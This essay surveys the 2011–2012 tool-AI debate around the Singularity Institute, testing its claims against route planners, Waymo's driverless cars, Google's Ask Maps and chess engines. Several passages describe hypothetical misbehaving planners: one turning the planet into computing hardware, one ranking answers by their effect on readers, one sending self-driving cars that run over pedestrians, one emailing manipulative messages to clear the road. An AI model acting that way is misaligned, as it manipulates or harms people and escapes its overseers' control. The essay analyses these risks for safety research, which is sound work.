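# Chess engines and map planners in the early tool-AI debate

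## The 2011–2012 argument over tools and agents

"Tool AI" is a proposal for building very capable artificial intelligence as software that works out which action would best serve some goal and only reports it to a person. An agent also carries out the action. Holden Karnofsky made the case for tools in 2011 and 2012, in an argument with people around the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here meant a computer far more intelligent than humans in every way that matters. Nobody had built one, so both sides argued from existing programs, mainly Google Maps but also the chess engine Rybka and IBM's quiz program Watson.

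### Who argued, and what hung on it

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which assesses charities and recommends a few to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). So the argument was about where donations should go, from start to finish.

The tool idea first came up in a phone call on 10 May 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also took part. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) contains the edited transcript and the emails that followed until 24 June. Karnofsky began by suggesting that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its designers could have it report the results and leave the acting to people.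 Tallinn worried that a powerful enough program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware just to find its answer, or to check it.

Five days later Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example. The user enters a destination, and the program shows directions and a picture of the route but doesn't drive the car. If something looks wrong, the user changes the request. He imagined an AGI working the same way for any goal, and the two men were soon calling it the "Google Maps AGI", or GMAGI.

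The public version came a year later, on 11 May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong, why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He first described the institute's case as he understood it. AGI might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. It would reshape the world to get the highest score, and humans would be unable to stop it. Somebody therefore had to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

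Karnofsky had three main objections. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the world's best experts had checked the Friendly function before anyone switched the machine on. He thought the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. He also thought its scenario was far too specific to be likely. The second objection mattered for the donation question because a tool AGI, if people could build one, might make the institute's research pointless. It could help humans study Friendliness much faster than the institute could, without a powerful agent running in the meantime. He thought the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

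Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and granted that the institute had never clearly answered the tool argument in writing. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of a paper on question-answering AI, posted a reply on 16 May. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, gave the main answer on 12 June in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a planning AI would need the same kind of safety experts as an agent, that it had hidden dangers of its own, and that the idea was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for leaving it out. Muehlhauser responded to the rest of the critique on 10 July. The two sides kept talking, and Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who at the renamed institute was doing what.

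### Two sets of instructions

Karnofsky defined his terms by describing two imaginary programs. They share their first instruction and differ in the second.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for a person: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, which other actions score well | Execute A |

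Watson is a real program that can run as either an agent or a tool. On the television quiz *Jeopardy!* it answered out loud, which put it in what Karnofsky called agent mode. The same software can do the same calculation but only display its top candidate answers, with a score beside each.

From this he concluded that wherever programmers can isolate step 1 as a distinct piece of the code, they can attach either version of step 2 to it. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, which can be called separability. He believed it held for most or all modern software. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence itself works this way, by considering several actions and scoring each before doing any. He allowed for exceptions, such as a copied and enhanced human brain that nobody understood from the inside. But such a machine would have no place to install a Friendly utility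 function either, so he didn't see how the exception helped the institute.

Because the data D in step 1 stays fixed, Karnofsky could answer an objection he had often heard, that a planner might act on the world by gathering information to improve its predictions. His tool would instead report that more data would help and suggest how to collect it. People could later let it collect some kinds of data unsupervised, once experience had shown those steps to be safe.

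In the tool version, neither step tells the program to make P high. Step 1 finds the action that would do so, and step 2 describes it. He therefore wrote that it was a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had also discussed the reverse step, turning a tool into an agent, in 2011. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to do this to the Google Maps AGI by adding a loop that kept querying it and acting on the answers. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." His own worry was that a greedy owner could ask the tool how to take over the world and then follow the directions.

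Karnofsky also wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software to date could run as a tool and that software kept growing more capable in new areas, so anyone who expected AGI to be different should explain why. At the end of the emails, Tallinn had understood Karnofsky to give a probability of at least 99% to a scenario in which the first AGI is a GMAGI, has no harmful side effects, and is never used to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself gave that scenario less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky answered that Tallinn's account of his position wasn't exactly right but was perhaps close enough for the moment. He thought it even more likely that narrower programs would overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed.

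### Is a tool just an oracle?

An AI that only answers questions was already called an oracle in the literature. Karnofsky and Tallinn used the word from their first conversation. Tallinn also passed on a classification from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. On 26 May 2011 Karnofsky said he thought of the Google Maps AGI as "a form of Oracle".

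By 2012 Karnofsky wanted to distinguish his tool from an oracle. He had come across two descriptions of oracles. One was an unfriendly AI locked in a box, with its own goals, from which humans tried to force answers. The other was an AI with a utility function so carefully designed that it wanted to answer helpfully, and he thought such a function would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. His tool was supposed to be neither, because it would have no wishes that people had to contain or design correctly.

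Some readers said Karnofsky had misunderstood oracles. As they used the word, an oracle was an AI with the goal of answering questions, and the locked box was a separate idea. Others objected to his idea of a tool. They argued that a program that handles one kind of problem by a well-understood method is ordinary narrow software, while a program that handles any problem has to search for the action that maximises whatever the user asked for, which makes it an oracle again. Tallinn had put much the same dilemma to Karnofsky a year earlier. He said that either GMAGI was safe only because it fell well short of humans at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or it was "an oracle in disguise" that looked safe because the two of them had only pictured it working on a narrow problem. Yudkowsky called the whole proposal a "planning Oracle".

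The best attempt to rescue the distinction between tools and agents is in the comments under Armstrong (2012), *Tools versus agents*. In the post, Armstrong imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all disease. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would list both and let people choose the second. (Armstrong later doubted that the list would be so short or the summaries so honest.) One commenter suggested that an oracle differs from a tool in how long its goal lasts. An oracle has a standing goal, such as giving good answers, which outlasts any single question and could give it a reason to meddle with the world beyond that question. A tool has only the parameter P it was given and reports which plans score highest on it. The commenter was not sure that this argument was coherent.

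Another commenter replied that everything depends on what P measures. Suppose engineers ask for help with a sturdy bridge. One program lists the plans that would produce a sturdy bridge. A second program picks the list most likely to lead to a standing bridge once the engineers read it. Both programs only print a list, but the second selects its list for its effect on the readers, which is the behaviour the word "tool" was meant to exclude.

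### Search, heuristics and two kinds of score

Much of the disagreement turned on what happens inside step 1, and for that the debaters needed some vocabulary from AI textbooks.

*Search* means examining possible sequences of actions before choosing one. For example, a person with four errands might think through different orders before leaving the house.

Four errands can be done in only 24 orders, but forty can be done in far too many to check them all, so a searcher needs some way of deciding where to look first. A *heuristic* is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. For example, a lost visitor who can see the station tower will try the streets that lead towards it. The straight-line distance to the tower ignores rivers and dead ends, but it is easy to judge and usually a good guide.

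An *evaluation function* scores a position without searching further. Similarly, a football fan who turns on a match at 3–0 with ten minutes left knows who is winning without imagining the remaining play. Chess programs need an evaluation function because they can't follow every line to the end of the game. Programmers can write the scoring rule by hand, or a program can acquire it through training, in which case it is a learned value.

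A *utility function* scores outcomes according to a planner's ultimate goals. A family uses one explicitly when it gives each possible holiday points for price, weather and travel time, then books the one with the highest total. The term is also used more loosely to describe behaviour. An onlooker who notices that a commuter always takes the cheapest train can say the commuter maximises money saved, even if the commuter has never calculated the savings. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps in this looser sense, as one could to any behaviour, but he denied that maximising one drove the program. His 2011 sketch of the GMAGI code did contain a function with that name, though the program was to construct it from each user's request.

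### Arguing from narrow programs

In 2012 nobody had a general planner, a system able to plan across many domains, including ones its builders had never described to it, so nobody could run one and observe it. Karnofsky didn't find the missing evidence in the institute's published work either. People had referred him to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) for the institute's basic position, and there he found a brief warning about oracles that relied on another paper, which assumed that an oracle would have its own drives. That left existing software as the evidence, and the argument turned to which software to look at.

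Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's examples with examples of software that acts without human approval. Such software reallocates a computer's memory, adjusts a car's fuel mixture, moves the arms of factory robots, and places trading orders within microseconds. He argued that software that offers suggestions looks typical because it is the software people see. Elsewhere, in his view, designers leave out human advice because it usually costs too much or adds too little.

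In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky also questioned the reliance on examples. He called it "reference class tennis", in which each player has a favourite category of past cases, insists that AI belongs in it, and declares the matter closed. He added that Google Maps was nowhere near as complex as the human brain. He cited the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest in recommending films, as a program whose workings were harder to explain. It blended 107 different algorithms. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He guessed that its builders had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, and he asked the institute for detailed examples of existing algorithms on which the tool approach had failed.

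Several of the claims on each side are specific enough to check against real programs:

- Choosing an action and executing it are distinct steps in the code, so a programmer can swap the second for a report. This is Karnofsky's separability.
- A program that scores options and displays the best one has no goal of its own and no reason to mislead its user.
- An interface can show a person why the program recommends what it does, even when its internal calculations look nothing like human thought. Karnofsky expected this to carry over to AGI, and Yudkowsky doubted it.
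- Superhuman programs mostly come from people who work out the right algorithm and give it fast hardware. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that programs which teach themselves from the rules alone were the exception.
- To out-plan humanity on a hard enough problem, a planner must be able to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky's test case was the Rubik's Cube.
- A planner for any problem differs in kind from a route finder or a chess engine, so the safety of the narrow programs is no guide to the general one. Tallinn and Yudkowsky both argued along these lines.
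- Left to themselves, developers will build tools first and hand over control only once they are confident it is safe.

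## Google Maps: a planner that reports a route

A route planner stores the road network as a graph. Each junction is a node, and each stretch of road between two junctions is an edge with a weight, such as the minutes it takes to drive. When someone asks for directions, the program has to find the route whose edges have the lowest total weight. Computer scientists call this the shortest-path problem, even when the weights are times rather than distances.

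A national road network has too many routes to compare one by one, so the program needs a search algorithm. The one that came up in the 2012 exchange was A*, a textbook algorithm that also works on puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube.

### A* on a map with four junctions

A* keeps a list of junctions it has reached but not yet looked beyond. For each one it adds two numbers. The first, g, is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to that junction. The second, h, is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining length. The sum g + h estimates the length of the whole route through that junction. At each step the program takes the junction with the lowest sum off the list and adds the junctions one road further on. It stops when it takes the destination off the list.

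Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G and can go through either A or B. The road from S to A takes 4 minutes and the road from A to G takes 5. The road from S to B takes 3 minutes and the road from B to G takes 8. The heuristic estimates 5 minutes from A to G and 3 minutes from B to G.

| Junction on the list | g | h | A* (g + h) | Weighted A* (g + 2h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
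| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| G, through B | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| G, through A | 9 | 0 | 9 | never reached |

From S the program puts A and B on the list. B has the lower sum, 6 against 9, so the program looks beyond B first and finds a route to G with a total of 11. It can't stop yet, because A is still on the list at 9 and might lead to a route with a lower total. It then looks beyond A and finds a route to G with a total of 9, which replaces the 11. G now comes off the list, and the program returns S–A–G.

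The estimate for B was too low (3 minutes instead of 8), but this only made the program search in the wrong place first. A* always finds the best route provided the heuristic never overestimates the time or distance remaining. For a planner that minimises distance, straight-line distance works because no road is shorter than a straight line.

Weighted A* trades some route quality for speed. It multiplies the heuristic by a weight before adding it, so the program favours junctions that look close to the destination. With a weight of 2, A gets 14 and B gets 9. The program looks beyond B first and finds G at 11. Since 11 is lower than 14, the program takes G off the list before looking beyond A and returns S–B–G, with a total of 11.

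That route is two minutes slower than the fastest one, but weighted A* with a weight of w never returns a route that takes more than w times as long as the fastest. Call the fastest time C. Until the search ends, some junction on the fastest route is waiting on the list with the correct value of g. Its h is no more than the true remaining time, so its g + wh can't exceed wC. G comes off the list only if its own g + wh is at least as low. Here wC is 18 minutes, and the route takes 11.

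The programmer knows in advance how large the error in a route can be, and an error means a slower drive. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply wrote that there are "no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A*". Another pointed out that when this kind of software goes wrong, it only gets its user lost.

### What a commercial planner adds

A service that answers route requests from all over the world needs much more than A*. Much of the work can happen before anyone asks for a route. For example, programmers can store the best path between two distant motorway junctions as a single extra edge. A later search can then cross the country in a few steps instead of passing through every junction. But these shortcuts go out of date when the edge weights they were computed from change.

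Travel times change constantly with traffic. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a study by Google, describes the program as using current and historical traffic trends. The study simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that people who used the app saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. For those whom the app directed away from their original route, the saving was 12.5%. Both figures are based on traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the roads were emptier than usual.

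Google also had to decide how to score routes. Drivers care about more than travel time, but few could say how many minutes they would give up to avoid an awkward turn. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a way to learn such preferences from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the routes people took and looks for a scoring rule that would make those routes good choices, whereas ordinary planning starts from the rule and finds a route.

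The problem was difficult because it involved hundreds of millions of states and hundreds of millions of recorded trips. The researchers compressed the graph and divided the work by area. They also combined a planner that needs little computation and picks a single best route with one that needs much more but gives a probability to each possible choice, which copes better with the untidy way people drive. An adjustable planning horizon sets how far ahead the second planner runs. The system improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide.

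### Does Google Maps maximise anything?

As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who likes the route can print it, email it to a friend or send it to a phone. Karnofsky meant the complete package, including the map display. He concluded that it had "no single parameter it is trying to maximize" and therefore no reason to trick anyone.

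The claim about the parameter is wrong if it is about the search, because A* minimizes a single number. That number can combine distance, traffic and tolls, but the program needs one total for each route before it can rank S–A–G above S–B–G. Karnofsky's own sketch of the Google Maps AGI had the same structure. It went through every possible action, calculated a utility for each, and kept the one with the highest utility so far.

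In an email of 17 May 2011, published in Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn wrote that pretty much every AI system contains smaller functions whose explicit goal is to maximise something. Karnofsky answered that people at the institute had often made this argument to him, but that it had never made sense to him, except perhaps for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

He can be read more charitably. The search minimises a cost, and then separate code draws the result on a map. A basic route finder doesn't compare ways of drawing the route to see which would have the best effect on the driver. In that sense the package as a whole has no parameter, even though a large part of it does. But then the program is harmless because of limits on its search.

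One is that the map stays fixed while the search runs. The fastest way to shorten the trip through A might be to clear the other cars off the road to G, but the 5 minutes is an input and the program can't change it. In 2012 a commenter imagined a program without this limit, "Google SuperMaps". Someone asks it for the fastest route from New York to Albany, and it diverts several self-driving cars to collect traffic information. The cars run over pedestrians. The commenter's solution was to forbid the program to alter anything outside its own scratch data and to let an engineer decide whether to gather more information. An ordinary route finder already works like this.

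The set of actions is fixed too, because A* only searches roads that somebody has put in the graph. The same commenter imagined telling a super-intelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible. The car sends emotionally manipulative emails to other people who would have been on the road, encouraging them to stay at home. The commenter saw no obvious fix for this case, and others replied that a car like that was already an agent. A route finder can't produce that plan because no edge in its graph represents sending an email.

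The basic program also has no model of its user. The trip through A has a cost of 9 whether or not the driver follows the directions. "Google Maps does not manipulate you, because it does not see you," another commenter wrote. If the designers added to each route's score the probability that the driver would accept it, the program would favor routes, and perhaps descriptions of routes, that people find persuasive. The costs that Google learned from drivers are a small step in this direction, since they contain information about people. But they describe which roads drivers tend to choose and don't predict how a particular person will react to what is on the screen.

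None of these limits comes from the program only reporting, since a programmer could remove them all and still have software that only prints directions. So Google Maps is good evidence that a planner with a fixed map, a fixed list of moves and no model of its user is safe to consult. It is much weaker evidence about a planner without those limits, and a Google Maps AGI would probably have to lack them.

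### Drivers who follow the directions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, who writes essays on AI and statistics, argues that even the ordinary version of Google Maps is less passive than it looks. Google Maps and the similar app Waze seem only to list possible routes, but people ask for directions because they intend to drive, and traffic patterns change when many drivers follow the app's suggestions. He calls these drivers "appendages" of the tool.

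He adds that the change can be for the worse, because the app looks for the best route for each driver separately. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. In a small example, forty drivers are going to the same town, and each has to use one narrow road and one wide road. A narrow road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes. Half the drivers take a narrow road first and the other half take one last, so each narrow road carries 20 cars and everyone arrives in 65 minutes.

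Now the council opens a short link that lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to use it takes about 41 minutes. Others follow until all 40 drivers are on both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to a wide road alone, because that trip would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. An app that correctly gave each driver the fastest route available at that moment would send them all over the link, and everyone would arrive 15 minutes later than before it opened.

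It is harder to establish whether navigation apps do this to real cities. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) tested this in simulation, using GPS records of how people travel, road networks from OpenStreetMap, and recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varying the share of drivers who followed the recommendations. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic they helped when few drivers used them, but the benefit weakened, disappeared or reversed as more drivers did. This simulated result is what we would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

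*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Google changed its routing in 10 large US cities for six months. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 stretches of road with a history of congestion. They increased the routing algorithm's penalty for using these stretches, so that the algorithm preferred alternatives with similar travel times.

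The experiment used a switchback design, in which the whole city alternated between the modified algorithm on some days and the normal one on others. Rerouting some trips at random and comparing them with the rest would not have worked, because sending one car elsewhere also speeds up the cars that stay behind.

The change affected under 2% of the trips observed. On the targeted stretches, speeds rose by around 2% (the median estimate, averaged across cities) and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars, speeds rose by around 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Drivers who didn't use the app also benefited.

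These effects are small, and the study compares one version of Google Maps with another, so it doesn't show how much congestion there would be if nobody had a navigation app. But it settles the main point in Gwern's favour, since a slight change to the weights in the route search altered traffic in ten cities while the program still only displayed routes.

It also complicates Karnofsky's point about trickery. The program in the experiment had no goal of misleading anyone, and the alternatives took about as long as the usual routes. But Google had decided that the route shown should serve everybody else on the road as well as the person who had asked. That was a considerate choice here, but a tool with no goals of its own will rank options by whatever criteria its owner sets, and the user may have no way of knowing what they are.

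Information from an app can change people's behaviour even when the app isn't steering them. *Navigating Change*, by Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, studied what happened when Google Maps began showing the live positions of buses and trains. The feature reached 128 transit systems at different times, so the researchers could compare places that had it with places that didn't have it yet. Three years after it arrived, ridership per head was 14% higher. Survey data on commuting suggested that some of the new passengers had switched from cars.

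The basic search in Google Maps treats traffic as given and doesn't pick routes in order to change it, so Gwern's objection doesn't show that Google Maps is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. But the data Karnofsky wanted to hold fixed is fixed only during a single request, because tomorrow's traffic figures will partly reflect the directions the app gives today.

### Connecting the planner to the car

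In May 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that Google Maps wouldn't drive anyone's car unless the owner managed to connect the car to it as a "master". Tallinn used that word for a program that queries a planner and acts on the answers. Karnofsky wrote that connecting one was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The example was odd because Google had announced its own self-driving car project seven months earlier.

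In 2012, a commenter compared looking up the way to the airport on Google Maps with jumping into a taxi and saying "Take me to the airport". The commenter pointed out that the taxi is often more useful, so people will build the agent. Gwern likewise argues that people want to be at their destination without doing any driving, not to be given good advice about the route.

That project became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and now runs driverless taxis. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the service operates in 11 US cities and has completed tens of millions of trips. So plenty of people found it tempting, but Karnofsky was right that it wasn't easy, and how it went wrong on freeways is directly relevant to his example.

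Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record on city streets. By the company's count, they drove over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes that caused serious injury or worse, the reduction was 95%.

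The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, got similar results from a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes and a 68% lower rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Austin was the exception, with a rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

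The comparison has some limits. Jacobs notes that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. The institute's figures also come from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo took passengers on freeways, and Waymo's own benchmark is for surface streets, so we can't tell from either how safe the cars are on a freeway.

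Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo resumed the trips in July. During the pause, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

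The corrections didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day but kept operating on city streets. It said the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

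A second recall followed, of about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Infobae says roadworks are hard for these cars because they rely on detailed maps made in advance, and a sudden closure makes the map wrong. The car then has to use its cameras and laser sensors to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures. In ambiguous situations it needs help from a remote human operator, who can't always respond in time on a fast road.

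An out-of-date map does little harm on a phone. If Google Maps sends a driver down a closed lane, the driver sees the cones and goes another way. The fixed map looked like a safety feature earlier because a person could check the plan against the road. A car that carries out its own plan has to detect the mistake itself. This supports Karnofsky's view that a tool is safer than an agent.

These accidents and near misses also differ from what Tallinn and Yudkowsky feared. The cars made mistakes about the road in front of them, and there is no sign that any of them pursued a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. The episode is more relevant to Karnofsky's expectation that developers will hand over control only when they are confident it is safe. Consistent with that expectation, the map came years before the taxi, and Waymo stopped voluntarily in May. But Waymo was confident enough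 to start again in July, and four months later a regulator had to intervene in California.

### A map that makes phone calls

In March 2026 Google Maps added Ask Maps, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini language model. Jacobs's *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"* describes a request for a vegetarian restaurant with a cosy atmosphere and a table for four at seven, halfway between two places in New York. The chatbot suggests several, the user chooses one, and Maps books it after a single tap. The same update added a display of the kind Karnofsky had hoped for, which shows why Maps recommends one route over another, for example to avoid roadworks or congestion.

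In August, Google added food ordering to its Ask Maps chatbot. The user picks a restaurant, and the chatbot puts the dish in the online shopping cart. The user then reviews and completes the order, according to Google's *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*. Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels* (2026) explains that the chatbot also compares hotel prices and checks for available rooms, but the user still has to click through to another website to book. Both features are close to Karnofsky's tool, because the program prepares the action and a person carries it out, although the person now has to do little more than tap once or twice.

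Since the update of 16 November, Ask Maps can also look for appointments with hairdressers, pet groomers, garages and repair services, and can telephone the business on the user's behalf. This is available only in the United States so far.

Reports differ on what the calls are for. Engadget's *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (2026) reports that the chatbot calls businesses to book appointments. International Business Times' *Google Maps Can Now Plan Your Entire Road Trip* reports that it calls to check availability, then lists free times for the user to choose from. The second account is more detailed and fits better with how Google handles food and hotels. In both accounts, once a user has asked for an appointment, the software can call a business and talk to whoever answers without another click from the user.

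If the calls are only to check availability, they belong to the first of Karnofsky's two steps, the calculation. The program acts on the world to find out what to recommend. Karnofsky had tried to rule this out by keeping the data fixed, but he allowed "some pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" to collect more, such as a query to one of Google's own services. A call to a nail salon goes further because it takes up the time of someone who never asked for it, but it is still a narrow and fairly harmless kind of action that Google chose in advance.

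The program can also draw on more information about its user than it could in 2012. In March, Google said that Ask Maps used only data from Maps, including saved places and past searches, and not Gmail. By August, users could connect their Gmail accounts, though the connection is off by default, and could let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. Details such as a hotel booking can improve the program's suggestions, and could also help make them more persuasive. Jacobs reports that Google's managers declined to discuss how the feature might make money in future, and that one of them said paid listings didn't currently affect its suggestions.

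## Rybka and Deep Blue: chess engines with hand-written search

A* only has to find the best route to a destination, because no opponent is trying to block the driver. In chess, an opponent chooses every second move and can spoil any plan that relies on weak replies. A chess program therefore has to look for the move that leaves it in the best position after the opponent's strongest reply.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

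The standard method is called minimax. The program builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, down to some depth. Its evaluation function scores each position at the bottom, with high scores good for the program and low scores good for the opponent. The program then works back up the tree, giving each position the lowest score among the positions directly below it if the opponent is to move, and the highest if the program is to move.

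Suppose the program can play move a or move b, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | first | 3 |
| a | second | 5 |
| b | first | 2 |
| b | second | not examined |

After a, the opponent would choose the reply worth 3, so a is worth 3. After b, the first reply is worth 2. The opponent would choose the second reply only if its score were lower, so b is worth at most 2. The program can therefore choose a without examining the second reply.

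This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, which is 3 once it has finished with a. Beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to. When alpha reaches or passes beta, the program skips the rest of that branch. Alpha-beta always returns the same score as full minimax, whereas weighted A* saves time by accepting a slightly worse route.

Alpha-beta can score far fewer positions than minimax. With n moves in every position and a depth of d, minimax scores n^d positions. If alpha-beta tries the best moves first, it scores only 2n^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. For the tree above, that makes 3 positions instead of 4. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. To look six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), minimax has to score about 1.8 billion positions, and alpha-beta at its best scores 85,749. Real engines don't always try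 the best move first, so the number of positions they score is between these two.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It ran on a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chess chips, and examined an average of 200 million positions per second. The chips generated moves, scored positions and controlled the alpha-beta search in hardware.

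People wrote most of the evaluation function. The designers set out to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip. A term is a rule such as a bonus for a rook on an open file or a penalty for an exposed king. They also added terms for known weaknesses of computer players, and left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky wrote, incorrectly, that Deep Blue rated positions with an algorithm "trained on millions of games". The Deep Blue team had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and used it mainly for the opening. For each position in the first 30 or so moves of those games, a program assigned a bonus or penalty to each move that had been played. This depended on how often grandmasters had chosen the move, how strong they were, how recently they had played it, how they had fared, and whether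 commentators had praised it. The bonus could reach half the value of a pawn, enough to influence the search without determining its choice.

The team did also experiment with tuning the evaluation function automatically, by checking how many grandmaster moves a shallow search could predict. They found this very difficult, and it gave them guidance for their own design work more than a finished function. So Deep Blue learned a little from past games, but from fewer than a million of them and mostly about openings. (The database did contain several million opening positions, which may be where the "millions" came from.)

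The mistake does not affect Yudkowsky's argument about explanations, discussed below. It matters more for Karnofsky's claim that most superhuman programs run algorithms that people worked out themselves. Karnofsky used chess as his example in the emails he and Tallinn published. Deep Blue fits the claim almost perfectly, but it would have been hard to reconcile with it if its judgement had come from millions of games.

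Programs for other board games already used machine learning. Three months after Kasparov's defeat, the Othello program Logistello, running on an ordinary PC, beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Machine learning had tuned every part of the program that helped choose its moves.

### One engine, two modes

Karnofsky mentions Rybka only once, in a list with Google Search, Siri and Watson, all of which he thought people could easily set up as tools. He used Watson to show how this would work, but a chess engine would have been a clearer example.

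Rybka, which topped the computer rating lists in the late 2000s, didn't draw a chessboard, so users ran it behind a separate display program. That program sent Rybka a position, and Rybka returned lines of text with the depth it had reached, a score, and the moves it expected from both sides. In analysis, the display program listed the best few moves with their scores, and the user decided what to do with them. In a game, the program played the top move. Rybka did the same kind of search in both cases.

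Chess engines are therefore plainly separable from the board. Their programmers had even standardised the division, so a user could combine one company's engine with another company's board.

But Deep Blue's match against Kasparov shows that the division guarantees very little by itself. Deep Blue had no arm, so a member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov, read each move from a screen and moved the piece. The software only reported each move to a person. Kasparov was still playing against Deep Blue, though, because the operator wasn't there to consider whether the moves were any good.

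In his second instruction for tools, Karnofsky asks for a summary of the likely consequences and for alternatives, which only make sense if someone is going to choose between them. A grandmaster who prepares for a tournament with Rybka makes that choice, but the IBM operator in Deep Blue's games against Kasparov did not, and to Kasparov the machine was an agent.

### Why stronger engines stayed on the board

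In 1988 Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It examined about 700,000 positions per second. Deep Blue was nearly 300 times as fast, but it still only played chess.

The reason is that the program searches a tree in which each node is a chess position and each branch is a legal move. A faster computer searches more of the same tree. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so a 300-fold increase in speed adds roughly three plies. However deep the search goes, it never reaches a position in which the opponent has a headache or somebody has tampered with the clock, because the move generator can't produce one.

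Some chess engines are so simple that their code makes it obvious they only turn a position into a move. *A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions* (Carlini, 2025) describes a program that consists entirely of text substitutions. Each one uses a regular expression, which is a pattern for finding text, and replaces whatever matches. The program takes a chessboard as text, runs the substitutions in order, and outputs a legal move. It looks two plies ahead, like the tree with moves a and b, and its author rates its play as "not entirely terrible". Rybka was vastly stronger, but it too only turned a position into a move.

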